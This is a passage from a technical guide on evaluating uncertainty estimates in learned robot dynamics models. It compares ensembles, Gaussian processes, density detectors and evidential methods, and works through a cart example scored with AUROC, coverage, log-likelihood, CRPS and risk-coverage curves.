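If two members predict one variable with the same standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to (μ_e − μ_f)² / (8σ²), which measures the gap between their means relative to the predicted noise. Two predictions 10 centimetres per second apart give a divergence of 3.1 if σ is 2, but only 0.125 if σ is 10. This scaling makes sense where σ is reliable, but σ is arbitrary outside the training region, so the divergence may fall just because σ happens to be large. A tester who uses a divergence should also record the spread between the means.

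### When the members agree on a wrong answer

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses probabilistic ensembles and states the assumption that members agree where there are data and disagree elsewhere. Nothing in the training enforces that disagreement. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that an ensemble never explicitly compares a query with the training inputs, so it detects an unfamiliar query only if its members happen to respond differently to it. Training the members on different bootstrap samples doesn't guarantee that they will disagree, because if nobody recorded a 10-newton push, no sample contains one. An ensemble has collapsed when its members extrapolate in the same way, which can happen because they usually share an architecture and a training method.

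Adding members doesn't help, because the spread between them doesn't measure the error they share. We can write each member's error as b + e_m, where b is common to all members and e_m varies independently between them with variance τ². The expected squared error of the average prediction over M members is b² + τ²/M, while the spread estimates only τ². More members make that estimate steadier but give no information about b. In Rocha and colleagues' repeating-sine experiment, most of the error was shared.

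An ensemble with few members also gives a noisy estimate of variance. If the members' predictions are normally distributed, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance with five members and 32% with twenty. A single query to a five-member ensemble is therefore weak evidence, and a test should average over many queries.

Hoang and Ngo (2020), in *Bayes-Adaptive Deep Model-Based Policy Optimisation*, trained ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 small networks from different starting weights on a toy problem with one input and little data. In every ensemble, the members behaved alike where there were no data. They then tried a Bayesian neural network, which treats the weights as uncertain and draws many plausible sets of them. To draw these sets, they trained one network in the ordinary way, continued with a noisy procedure called stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte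 Carlo, and saved the weights every 200 steps. The sampled networks did differ from one another away from the data. However, the comparison favoured their own method, and they left the action out, so the experiment doesn't show how either method handles an unfamiliar action.

Later tests have given mixed results:

- *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) tested networks that predict the energy of carbon structures. For every type of ensemble and every form of carbon, uncertainty decreased as the models extrapolated further. One suggested cause is the tanh function, which levels off for large inputs. Hoang and Ngo's toy networks used tanh too.
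- *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a published world model for robots. Over all rollouts together, disagreement had a correlation of 0.605 with error, but within a single rollout it was 0.419. Disagreement was therefore better at identifying which rollouts would go wrong than at identifying when. At a fixed depth the correlation was at least 0.582, so it was not simply a result of both quantities growing with every step.
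- *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) comes closest to the four-cell test. With five separately trained copies of one latent world model, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 under the kind of actions the task policy takes, and 0.027 under random ones. When the researchers varied the starting context and the actions independently, the correlation got worse as either moved away from the data.

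The last of these is the most worrying for a tester, because disagreement was useful near the training data but failed away from it, where a tester needs it. Combining disagreement with a score for how well the data supported each query ranked the errors better than disagreement alone.

Dropout is a way to get several predictions with less computation. The user queries a single network repeatedly, say 20 times, switching off a different random set of units each time. In the random-action test of Wen and colleagues, dropout uncertainty on one walking task rose to 4.37 times its former value in one world model and fell to 0.05 times in another. A small separate ensemble fitted to each model's latent states did better, but the disagreement among its members still fell in three of sixteen combinations of model and task.

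### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its user chooses a kernel, k(x, x′), which specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related. For a dynamics model, an input x is a state-action pair. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²))

Here σ_f² is the prior variance, meaning the variance before there are any data, and ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which the function's values remain closely related. After training on n inputs, the variance at a query x* is

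v(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k*

K is the n-by-n table of kernel values between training inputs, k* lists the kernel values between the query and each training input, and σ_n² is the noise variance. The subtracted term is how much the data reduce the uncertainty. Far from the data, every entry of k* approaches zero, so this term does too, and the variance returns to σ_f². This rise in uncertainty follows from the formula, whereas in an ensemble it depends on how much the trained members disagree.

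How far away "far" is depends on ℓ. With a single noise-free training point at distance d, the formula becomes σ_f² (1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)). Suppose that point is a 2-newton push and the query is a 10-newton push from the same state, so d is 8 newtons:

| Length scale | Variance at 10 newtons, as a share of the prior variance |
|---|---|
| 2 newtons | Almost 100% |
| 8 newtons | 63% |
| 40 newtons | 4% |

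The recorded outcomes don't appear in the variance formula and usually affect the variance only through ℓ, σ_f and σ_n, which the user chooses to make the data as probable as possible. If speed rose in a straight line with force over all the gentle pushes, a long length scale ℓ fits well and the model gives a low variance for harder pushes, even if the wheels slip at 8 newtons. The variance is reliable only if the function varies outside the training region much as it does inside.

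Many users fit a separate length scale for each input. If the recorded pushes were so alike that their differences hardly affected the outcome, the length scale for force could become very long. The variance would then rise for an unfamiliar position but barely change for an unfamiliar push. The cell with a familiar state and a new action would reveal this problem.

Exact Gaussian processes also need a lot of computation, because the number of operations needed to invert K grows with n³. A million transitions would take about 10¹⁸ operations. Approximations reduce this, but Chua and colleagues note that these models also work poorly with many input dimensions, and that common kernels are suited to smooth behaviour, not to a robot making contact with things. The cart's collision with the stop is an example of such contact.

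### Density and novelty scores

A separate detector can measure how unusual a query is compared with the training data. It does not need an uncertainty estimate from the dynamics model, but it does need the model's training data or very similar data.

Hao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Motion Simulator*, did this for MoSim, a model that predicts a robot's physical state. They fitted a normalising flow, an invertible network that turns simple Gaussian noise x into something distributed like the training data. Running it backwards gives the log density of any state s:

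log p(s) = log p_base(x) + log |det J|, with x = f⁻¹(s)

J is the matrix of derivatives of f⁻¹ and accounts for how much the network stretches or squeezes space. The reward for an agent trained inside MoSim included a penalty of sigmoid((log p(s) − τ)/α) − 1, which is close to 0 for common states, −½ at the cut-off τ and close to −1 for very rare states. α sets how sharply the penalty changes. Without the penalty, the agent's score on the half-cheetah task levelled off around 100 and then declined as its behaviour moved away from the training data. Adding the penalty stopped the decline, and the score passed its earlier maximum.

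The density in that formula depends only on the state. For the cart, a 1-newton push and a 10-newton push from the middle of the track would get the same score, so half of the four-cell test would be meaningless. A tester who uses a flow should fit it to state-action pairs.

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added a detector to DINO-WM that checks the predicted states. It is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. They trained it on latent states from the same images as the world model, expecting it to reconstruct unfamiliar states badly. For each candidate plan, the planner then minimised

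L = L_goal + w Σ L_rec

where L_goal is the distance from the final predicted state to the goal, L_rec is the reconstruction error of each predicted state along the way, and w is a weight. They measured how far the final arrangement of objects was from the goal. Compared with plain DINO-WM, this distance fell by 7% for a pile of small particles, 27% for a rope and 42% for a cloth.

These gains are probably overstated. Each method ran on only five scenes per task, and the reported figures use the best of the four weights for each task. The result for the particles was worse with the smallest weight than without the detector.

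Scoring the predicted state also has a weakness. Suppose the cart model has learned to treat every push above 2 newtons as a 2-newton push. Its prediction for a 10-newton push is badly wrong, but the predicted state resembles those in the training data, so the autoencoder reconstructs it well and the novelty score is low. A correct prediction of a state the cart has never reached, however, would get a high score. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that their method is biased against unseen states.

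All these detectors measure how unfamiliar an input is, not how wrong the prediction is. The cart may have hit the stop hundreds of times in the training data without the model learning to predict the bounce. A density score would then indicate low uncertainty where the model is wrong. It can also reject accurate predictions because their inputs are unfamiliar, so a test that uses a density score should count how often this happens.

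### Evidential scores and learned trust

An evidential model tries to state how much evidence it has for a prediction as well as the prediction itself. Wen and colleagues built this into world models whose latent state consists of categorical variables, each with K possible classes. For each variable, their network outputs an amount of evidence e_i for every class, with total S. The doubt and the predicted probabilities are

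u = W / (W + S) and p_i = (1 − u) e_i/S + u/K

where W is a fixed prior weight, usually 2. If the same pair occurred eight times and led to three classes 6, 2 and 0 times, then S is 8, u is 0.2 and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. With no evidence, u is 1 and every class is equally likely. In a table that simply counted transitions, u would be 1 for a pair nobody had recorded, even if its state and its action had each occurred many times separately. DreamerV3, in contrast, mixes a fixed 1% of uniform probability into every prediction, which amounts to claiming an evidence total of 198 for every pair, recorded or not.

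With a network instead of a table, however, fitting the predictions can't determine S. Wen and colleagues prove that the example's probabilities are equally compatible with totals of 8, 18 and 198. They therefore add a penalty to the training loss that pulls the evidence towards zero, so that evidence should remain only where recorded transitions support it. Their proofs treat each state-action pair separately, but in a real network all pairs share the same weights, so whether evidence decreases away from the data has to be tested.

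Their measure of uncertainty rose under random actions, to 5.62 times its former value with OC-STORM on the walking task and to 1.15 times with R2-Dreamer in the game Crafter, where a rival measure rose to 1.14 times. An ordinary evidential output fitted to the frozen models stayed between 0.99 and 1.03 times its former value throughout, so not every evidential method works equally well.

They also compared doubt with actual error, which is more useful to a tester. They converted the doubt at each step into a trust value and multiplied these values along each rollout, so ten steps with a doubt of 0.2 leave a trust of about 0.12. Among predictions at the same depth, discarding the least trusted fifth reduced the remaining error by up to 23%. The method adds no parameters or extra passes through the network, but it changes how the model is trained. The same formula gave little response when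 applied to an unmodified model.

Earlier papers had raised serious objections to evidential methods. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) compared their output with a reference distribution, which describes how the fitted prediction would vary if the model were retrained on fresh data, and concluded that they do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found that the epistemic uncertainty these methods report need not vanish even with infinite data. They accept that the methods can work well in practice, but argue that they do so despite their poor uncertainty estimates. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) adds that the gradients vanish on samples to which a model assigns no evidence,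 so it can't learn from the samples where learning is most needed.

Wen and colleagues accept that the fit does not determine the total evidence, but reply that their penalty does. However, their own theorem implies that doubt never falls below K, the number of classes, times the smallest true probability. If a transition can lead to three classes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, doubt stays at 0.6 or more however often the transition occurs. If the classes are equally likely, doubt stays at 1, the same as for an unrecorded pair. Shen and colleagues' objection therefore still applies when the system is random. In a nearly deterministic system, the smallest probability is close to zero, so the problem mostly disappears.

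### Can one probability distribution express ignorance?

An older dispute about probability underlies the choice of measure. A probability of 0.5 that the cart's wheels will slip under a 10-newton push could mean that they slipped in half of a thousand trials, or that nobody has any idea whether they will.

Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, argue that a single distribution can't fully express a lack of knowledge, because it must divide all the probability among the outcomes even when there is no basis for doing so. A Bayesian must also choose a prior, and no prior is neutral. For example, a flat prior over a cart's friction is not flat over its stopping distance, even though not knowing the friction means not knowing the stopping distance. They propose using a set of probabilities. With no data, the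 probability that the cart slips can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and this interval narrows as evidence comes in.

A Bayesian can reply that a distribution over the probability of a slip distinguishes having no trials from having many evenly divided ones, even though the probability is 0.5 in both cases. With a flat prior and no earlier trials, one observed slip raises the probability of another from 0.5 to 0.67. After a thousand evenly divided trials, one more slip raises it only to about 0.5005. Manchingal and colleagues concede that hierarchical Bayesian models, which put priors over priors, can represent epistemic uncertainty, but object that these models require too much computation in large problems.

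Choosing a prior is still difficult for the Bayesian, but using a set of probabilities involves a similar choice. If the set contains every possible prior, the interval for each class's probability stays at 0 to 1 after any finite amount of data. Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model of 1996 avoids this by fixing the same total weight W for every prior in the set. After N observations, of which n_i fell in class i, the probability of that class lies between n_i/(N + W) and (n_i + W)/(N + W). The width of this interval is W/(N + W), which is the same as the doubt u in a table of counts, so in this simple case both sides of the dispute would give a tester the same number.

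There isn't yet practical evidence that sets work better for dynamics models. Manchingal and colleagues report that methods based on sets did better than Bayesian networks and ensembles at recognising unfamiliar images, but they discuss regression, which includes predicting a cart's next position, mainly as future work. One of their methods reports the lowest and highest probability that an existing ensemble predicts for each class, instead of an average. This keeps information that averaging loses, but the interval is still narrow if the ensemble has collapsed.

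### Models that state no uncertainty

Some models return only a predicted state or a video clip, and the tester may have no access to their internals. If the output is random, the tester can send the same query 50 times and measure the spread of the answers. Like the variance a single network predicts, this spread reflects the distribution the model has learned, so it does not necessarily widen outside the training region, and it is zero if the model returns the same wrong answer every time.

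To estimate epistemic uncertainty for random generators, *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) trained three of them separately and compared their expected outputs instead of individual samples, so that sampling noise did not count as disagreement. This requires training the model several times, which an outside tester usually can't do. (Some video models do provide confidence maps, which the section on images and video covers.)

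A model that can predict over different lengths of time allows a consistency check. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) compares one prediction over a time T with two successive predictions over T/2. If they differ, at least one of them is wrong. The model had learned to predict up to 64 steps ahead. In simulations of gas flow, the check separated high-error predictions from the rest with an AUROC of at least 0.96 at horizons up to 96 steps. In a simulated chemical reaction, performance dropped at 160 steps. These tests went beyond the training horizon, which is different from testing new states or actions. The check can also miss errors when predictions are consistent but wrong, so a cart model that ignored the push could pass it perfectly.

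The remaining option is to fit a separate detector to the training data, or to similar data if the company won't release the original data. A pass would then apply only to the model used with the detector.

### The measures compared

Where possible, a tester should record two measures that fail for different reasons, such as ensemble disagreement and a density score over state-action pairs. Using any measure as an alarm also requires a cut-off, which a later section covers.

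| Measure | Cost | What it detects | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single network's own variance | Nothing extra | Randomness in the recorded outcomes | Missing data |
| Ensemble disagreement | M trainings, and M passes per query | Queries on which the members' extrapolations differ | Errors that all members share |
| Dropout | One training, and about 20 passes per query | Predictions that change when units are switched off | Unfamiliar actions in some models, where it can even fall |
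| Gaussian process variance | About n³ operations for n training points | Distance from the data, relative to the length scale | New behaviour beyond the data, and inputs with a long length scale |
| Density of the query | One extra model and the training data | Rare states or pairs | Errors in familiar places, and new actions if it covers only states |
| Reconstruction error of the predicted state | One extra model and the training data | Predictions unlike any recorded state | Wrong predictions that look ordinary |
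| Evidential doubt | Retraining with a changed loss, but no extra passes | Pairs with little supporting evidence | The difference between randomness and ignorance |
| Probability intervals from an ensemble | The same as the ensemble | The range of the members' probabilities | Errors that all members share |
| Repeated sampling | Many passes per query | Randomness the model has learned | Wrong answers that it repeats |
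| One long step against two short ones | Three passes per query | Inconsistent predictions | Errors that are consistent across step lengths |

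## Scoring the test, with a worked example

For each query, the tester now has a prediction, a measure of uncertainty and a true outcome. The scores in this section measure whether uncertainty separates queries inside the training region from those outside it, whether it matches the size of the errors, and whether it ranks the errors, so that discarding the most uncertain predictions also discards the worst ones. A model can do well on one of these and fail another, so the worked example uses four small models, each with a different pattern of results.

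### A cart, a patch of sand and four models

The cart in this example is simpler than the earlier one. It has no momentum, so its state is just its position x in metres, and a command a moves it according to

x′ = x + 0.1 · g(x) · tanh(a) + noise

The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, or 1 centimetre. Tanh is nearly linear for small commands and levels off at 1 for large ones, so even a very large command moves the cart only about 10 centimetres. The factor g(x) is 1 up to x = 1. From x = 1.5 onwards, sand covers the track and g drops to 0.2, so the cart moves only a fifth as far. Positions between 1 and 1.5 are a buffer with no queries.

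The training data consist of 1,000 steps, with x and a drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They include no sand and only slight evidence that the motor levels off.

Model A predicts a movement proportional to the command, w·a. Least squares gives w = 0.1 · E[a·tanh(a)] / E[a²]. Over the training commands, the two averages are 0.2812 and 0.3333, so w is about 0.0844. The residual variance is 0.000112, of which 0.0001 comes from the noise and 0.000012 from fitting a straight line to a slight curve. Model A therefore gives every prediction a standard deviation of about 0.0106. It looks well calibrated on held-out data from the same range, where its 90% intervals contain 90% of the outcomes.

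Here is one query from each of the four cells:

| Query (x, a) | What is new | True average change | Model A's prediction | Error | Error in stated standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5) | Nothing | 0.0462 | 0.0422 | 0.0040 | 0.4 |
| (0, 3) | The action | 0.0995 | 0.2531 | 0.1536 | 14.5 |
| (2, 0.5) | The starting state | 0.0092 | 0.0422 | 0.0329 | 3.1 |
| (2, 3) | Both | 0.0199 | 0.2531 | 0.2332 | 22 |

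These errors are distances from the true average change, so they leave out the noise. On a real system, the tester would have to estimate that average by repeating each query. With 100 repeats, the estimate would have a standard error of 0.001, small enough to measure even the error of 0.004.

The other three models are variations on Model A:

- **Model B** is a bootstrap ensemble of copies of Model A. The members' fitted values of w have a standard deviation of about 0.0006, so the members' predictions differ by about 0.0006 times the size of the command.
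- **Model C** copies Model A inside the training region. Outside it, Model C predicts no movement, with a standard deviation of 0.1, much as a Gaussian process returns to its prior.
- **Model D** gives Model C's outside answer everywhere, even where it has plenty of data.

### Does uncertainty separate inside from outside?

The usual score here is the AUROC, this time as the chance that a randomly chosen outside query has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen inside query. With m outside queries and n inside queries, and ties counting as half,

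AUROC = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ [ 1(uᵢ > uⱼ) + ½ · 1(uᵢ = uⱼ) ]

where uᵢ is the uncertainty of an outside query and uⱼ that of an inside query. A second score is closer to how an alarm works in practice. The tester chooses the cut-off that catches 95% of the outside queries, then reports the share of inside queries that also set off the alarm.

Suppose the outside commands have sizes between 2 and 4 and the outside positions lie between 1.5 and 2.5. For Model B, we use the disagreement between members as the uncertainty. It grows with the size of the command, so every outside command gets a higher score than every familiar one, and the AUROC is 1. For new starting states with familiar commands, the AUROC is 0.5 because no member uses x, so for a given command the ensemble's prediction and disagreement are the same on sand as on the clear track.

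Pooling the three outside cells hides this failure because the pooled AUROC is 0.83, which many readers would accept. To catch 95% of the pooled outside queries, the alarm has to catch 85% of those in which only the starting state is new. Their scores have the same distribution as the inside scores, so the alarm also goes off for 85% of the inside queries. The tester should therefore compare each outside cell with the baseline separately.

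Model C has an AUROC of 1 in every comparison. Models A and D have 0.5 throughout because their uncertainty never changes.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Model B has an AUROC of 1 for unseen commands even though its disagreement at (0, 3) is only 0.0018, while the error is 0.154. A low AUROC can also be harmless if the model generalises correctly. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that common uncertainty measures correlated more with the model's error than with distance from the data. So a tester should always print the raw error next to the AUROC.

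It is also safer to compare inside and outside queries from the same stage of an episode. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a learned model's error changes over an episode even when nothing unusual happens. If the inside queries come from early in an episode and the outside queries from later, a detector can score well just from this drift.

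### Does uncertainty match the size of the error?

The simplest check is coverage, the share of true outcomes that fall within the model's intervals:

coverage = (1/N) Σᵢ 1(lowerᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ upperᵢ)

For a normal distribution, the 90% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations, and about 90% of outcomes should fall inside it. If the share that does, called the coverage, is lower, the model is overconfident. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* that a model can reach any coverage by widening its intervals, so coverage means little without the average width. One of the scores they review, the coverage width-based criterion, multiplies the width by a penalty that grows exponentially as coverage falls below its target. In the example below, coverage falls to zero and the penalty becomes too large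 to be informative, so it is clearer to report coverage and width separately.

The second score is the negative log-likelihood. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

NLL = ½ log(2πσ²) + (x′ − μ)² / (2σ²)

This is the training loss from the first section, apart from a constant. Lower is better. It is often negative because probability densities can exceed 1. Measuring position in centimetres would add 4.6 to every value, so only differences between values in the same units are meaningful.

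For each of the four queries, the table gives the half-width of the 90% interval, the coverage, and the negative log-likelihood averaged over the noise:

| Model | (0, 0.5), nothing new | (0, 3), new action | (2, 0.5), new state | (2, 3), both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 cm, 89%, −3.1 | 1.7 cm, 0%, 102 | 1.7 cm, 6%, 1.7 | 1.7 cm, 0%, 240 |
| B | 1.7 cm, 89%, −3.1 | 1.8 cm, 0%, 99 | 1.7 cm, 6%, 1.7 | 1.8 cm, 0%, 233 |
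| C | 1.7 cm, 89%, −3.1 | 16 cm, 100%, −0.9 | 16 cm, 100%, −1.4 | 16 cm, 100%, −1.4 |
| D | 16 cm, 100%, −1.3 | 16 cm, 100%, −0.9 | 16 cm, 100%, −1.4 | 16 cm, 100%, −1.4 |

At (0, 3), the log-likelihoods of Models A and C differ by about 103, so Model C assigned the true outcome a probability density more than 10⁴⁴ times higher. Most of the difference comes from Model A's error of 14.5 standard deviations, which contributes half of 14.5², or about 105. The first term of the formula subtracts 3.6, and the noise adds about 0.4.

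Model B barely improves on Model A. Disagreement among its members raises its total standard deviation at (0, 3) only from 0.0106 to 0.0107. It has a perfect AUROC for unseen actions, yet none of its 90% intervals for this action contains the outcome. The members all represent movement as proportional to the command, so they make nearly the same error.

Models C and D are identical in all three outside cells, so a test that scored only those cells would rate them equally. Only the inside cell shows that Model D is useless. Its intervals there are more than nine times as wide as necessary, and its score is −1.3 instead of −3.1.

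Model C succeeded partly because its prior was well chosen. The prior's standard deviation of 0.1 happens to match the furthest the cart can move in one step. If the model had reverted to 0.01 instead, it would have failed at (0, 3) as well, with an error of about 10 standard deviations.

The third score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework* (2021) gives it in a form that is easy to compute from samples:

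CRPS = E|X − x′| − ½ E|X − X*|

Here X and X* are independent draws from the model's forecast. The first term is the average distance from a draw to the true outcome, and the second adjusts for the forecast's spread. For a model that returns a single prediction, the CRPS is the absolute error. It has the same units as the state, which makes it easier to interpret than a log-likelihood. The tester can also compute it for a model that produces only samples.

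At (0, 3), the CRPS is 14.8 centimetres for Model A and 6.0 for Model C, so C is still better, but only by a factor of 2.5. At (2, 0.5), their scores are nearly equal, at 2.7 and 2.4 centimetres, even though Model A's interval misses the outcome 94% of the time. Inside the training region, the CRPS is 3.2 centimetres for Model D and 0.6 for Model A.

The two scores differ because the log score penalises large misses more heavily than the CRPS does. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) shows that, for a normal forecast, the log score grows with the square of the distance between forecast and outcome, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to it. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) adds that the log score penalises overconfidence much more severely than underconfidence.

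We can see how far apart they are by taking a forecast with the correct mean and the wrong standard deviation:

| Stated standard deviation | Extra negative log-likelihood | Extra CRPS, in true standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too small | 47 | 0.18 |
| Ten times too large | 1.8 | 1.8 |

On this measure, the CRPS penalises excessive caution ten times as much as excessive confidence, so it would be a poor choice as the only score in a test for confident extrapolation. The negative log-likelihood has the opposite weakness, because a few terrible predictions can dominate its average. A single query like Model A's at (0, 3) among 200 otherwise good ones would raise the average by about 0.5. The tester should also report the median and examine the worst queries individually.

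Wibbeke and colleagues compared calibration scores for models that predict numbers across 26 datasets and found that the scores often contradicted one another, which would let someone pick whichever score made a method look successful. They found the coverage width-based criterion and the expected normalised calibration error most dependable. The latter groups predictions by their stated uncertainty and compares that uncertainty with the typical error in each group. But it would put all of Model A's predictions in one group, averaging good ones with terrible ones. The tester should choose the scores before seeing the results and calculate them separately for each cell.

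### Does uncertainty rank the errors?

A planner that only needs to avoid its worst predictions can use any uncertainty score that ranks predictions by the size of their error, even if the scores themselves are too large or too small. The usual measure of this is Spearman's rank correlation, which is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of values. It is 1 if the most uncertain prediction has the largest error, the second most uncertain has the second largest, and so on.

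On our four queries, Model B has a rank correlation of 0.89 and Model C has 0.77. Model C scores lower because it gives the same uncertainty to three outside queries whose errors differ. Model B scores higher even though its errors are 14 to 131 times its disagreement. No single multiplier could correct its disagreement values, because the ratio is about 14 in the baseline cell and 87 for the unseen action.

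The same pattern appears in a real robot model. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between disagreement and error for the released version of the model over the first 100 steps of a rollout. If the ensemble were calibrated, about 68% of errors would be smaller than its disagreement, but only 4.6% were. Even after one step, only 16% were. The paper also gives a quick check, which is the average absolute error divided by the average stated standard deviation. This ratio should be about 0.8 for a calibrated normal forecast, but it was 8.3 for the released model after one step.

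A correlation between uncertainty and squared error shows whether a model tends to be less certain where it is less accurate, which is useful, but not whether its intervals contain the outcomes. Multiplying every stated uncertainty by 100 would leave the correlation unchanged. Researchers sometimes present such a correlation as evidence of calibration. For example, *MetaKoopman* (2026), which introduces a method for learning dynamics that can adapt to new conditions, reports correlations of 0.68 to 0.72 on three datasets and concludes that its uncertainty is well calibrated.

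Rank correlations also depend on how we group the queries. Within the cell with new starting states, Model B's disagreement and its error both grow with the size of the command, so the rank correlation between them is 1, even though the model has not responded to the sand at all. A report therefore needs both the correlation within a cell, which shows whether the model ranks those queries by error, and the AUROC, which shows whether it treats the cell differently from the baseline.

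Another way to judge a ranking is to suppose that the user accepts only the most certain predictions. We sort the queries from most to least certain and plot the average error of the accepted ones against the share of queries accepted:

R(i) = (1/i) × (sum of the errors of the i most certain predictions)

Most papers call this the risk-coverage curve, where "coverage" means the share of queries answered, not interval coverage. For Model B, the average error over all four queries is 10.6 centimetres. If the user accepts only the two with low disagreement, it drops to 1.8 centimetres. With a perfect ranking, accepting only one would reduce the error to 0.4 centimetres. Model B can't do that reliably because it gives (0, 0.5) and (2, 0.5) the same uncertainty.

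*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) favours this curve over the AUROC because it shows the trade-off between performance and the burden of rejecting predictions, such as a slower planner or a person having to check the plan. The curve also reflects how accurate the predictions are. An inaccurate model can have a high AUROC by detecting its own errors well, even if another model makes fewer errors.

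The area under the curve summarises the curve in one number, but it can mislead. Written as a weighted sum of the errors, the area gives the error on the most certain of N queries a weight of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, while the average weight is 1. With 800 queries the largest weight is about 7.3, so a single confident mistake can have a large effect. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) gives an example in which the area improved even though both the model's accuracy and its ability to detect its own errors got worse. The paper proposes dividing by all N queries instead of only the accepted ones, so that the weights fall evenly from 1 to almost 0. A tester looking for confident mistakes may prefer the original area's heavier weights, but should then say so and show the whole curve.

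A single threshold gives one point on the curve. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* tested one threshold on cart-pole by applying the same 32 actions in every state of a grid. Every state-action pair that its model classed as certain enough had an error below 0.01. This is the right kind of check, especially since the actions did not depend on the state. But a model that accepted only one very easy pair could also pass, so the result should include the share of pairs accepted.

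Uncertainty about a prediction is different from danger. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compared ensemble disagreement with how close a robot was to a collision, over about 50,000 states, and found a correlation of only 0.108. This is a reason for caution when using disagreement to avoid obstacles, but it doesn't show that the disagreement was wrong. A good model should predict with low uncertainty that driving into a wall causes a crash. The comparison also averaged disagreement over 20 actions in each state, which removes any difference between safe and dangerous actions.

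### How many queries are enough?

If the true coverage is 90% and the tester makes 200 independent queries in a cell, the standard error of the measured coverage is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. A measured value from 86% to 94% is consistent with the target. Halving the standard error takes 800 queries. For the other scores, 200 queries per cell give a standard error of about 0.03 for an AUROC near 0.5 and about 0.07 for a rank correlation near zero. Two hundred queries are more than enough to detect failures as large as Model A's, but too few to tell 90% coverage from 88%.

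The queries have to be independent, and steps from the same rollout are not, because errors carry over from one step to the next. If each rollout has m steps and the results of any two steps in it have a correlation of ρ, then n rollouts are worth about

n·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent queries. Ten rollouts of 20 steps look like 200 queries, but with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about 19. The standard error of the coverage is then almost 7 points instead of 2.

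In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, 10,000 recorded time steps yield only 20 separate trajectories of 400 steps, and only four of those come from the two episodes held out from its main models. Even if one model beats another on all four, the two-sided p-value is 1/8, the chance that four fair coins all land the same way up. Testing three retrained copies of a model on the same trajectory does not give three independent results. The paper calculates confidence intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole trajectories with replacement, recalculates the score each time and takes the middle 95% of the results.

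Two hundred queries to one saved model show only how well that model works. If the claim is about a training method, the tester must train several models with it and report how much the scores vary between runs. Predicting several state variables per query does not multiply the sample size, since errors in position and velocity are usually correlated. Coverage is still worth reporting for each variable, because a model may be calibrated for position and far too confident about velocity.

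Coverage can look right when pooled over many episodes but be wrong on individual trajectories. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* tried to correct the disagreement by multiplying it by a separate factor for each prediction length, fitted on some episodes and tested on others. Pooled over all the unseen episodes at 100 steps, 67% of errors were smaller than the rescaled disagreement, almost exactly the 68% target. But when each factor was scored on individual held-out trajectories at each length, it met the calibration standard in only 72 of 180 cases. On the released model, a similar correction fixed the coverage at one standard deviation, but coverage at two standard deviations was 84% instead of 95%, because very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. Checking coverage at two levels, such as 68% and 95%, is therefore worthwhile.

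### Checks for models that guide decisions

One-step scores do not show whether a model's uncertainty is good enough for choosing actions. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that researchers often support claims about decision-making with evidence about something weaker, such as how realistic a predicted video looks. They want anyone who presents a world model to state its intended tasks, actions, prediction length and use, and the kind of uncertainty it provides.

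For the uncertainty itself, they propose that a low score should reliably mean a small error in the predicted value of a policy:

P( |Ĵ − J| ≤ ε given u ≤ α ) ≈ 1 − δ

J is the average total reward the policy actually earns, and Ĵ is the model's prediction of it. The user chooses the tolerable error ε, the uncertainty limit α and the acceptable failure rate δ.

We can apply the same formula to one-step predictions. Suppose a user of Model B accepts predictions with a disagreement of at most 1 millimetre and can tolerate an error of 2 centimetres in the predicted average position. Predictions for every familiar command meet this limit. All accepted predictions are within the tolerance in the baseline cell, but only 31% are on the sand. A mixture with equal numbers from the two cells would give about 65%. Model D's disagreement never falls below the limit, so none of its predictions are accepted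 and it can't violate the condition. This is another reason to report the share of queries that a model answers.

Yu and colleagues list six ways to report on uncertainty in practice:

- risk-coverage curves
- the correlation between error and uncertainty
- abstention performance, or how much results improve when the model can decline to answer
- pessimistic-planning performance, or how well a planner does when it treats uncertainty as a cost
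- the Brier score
- the expected calibration error

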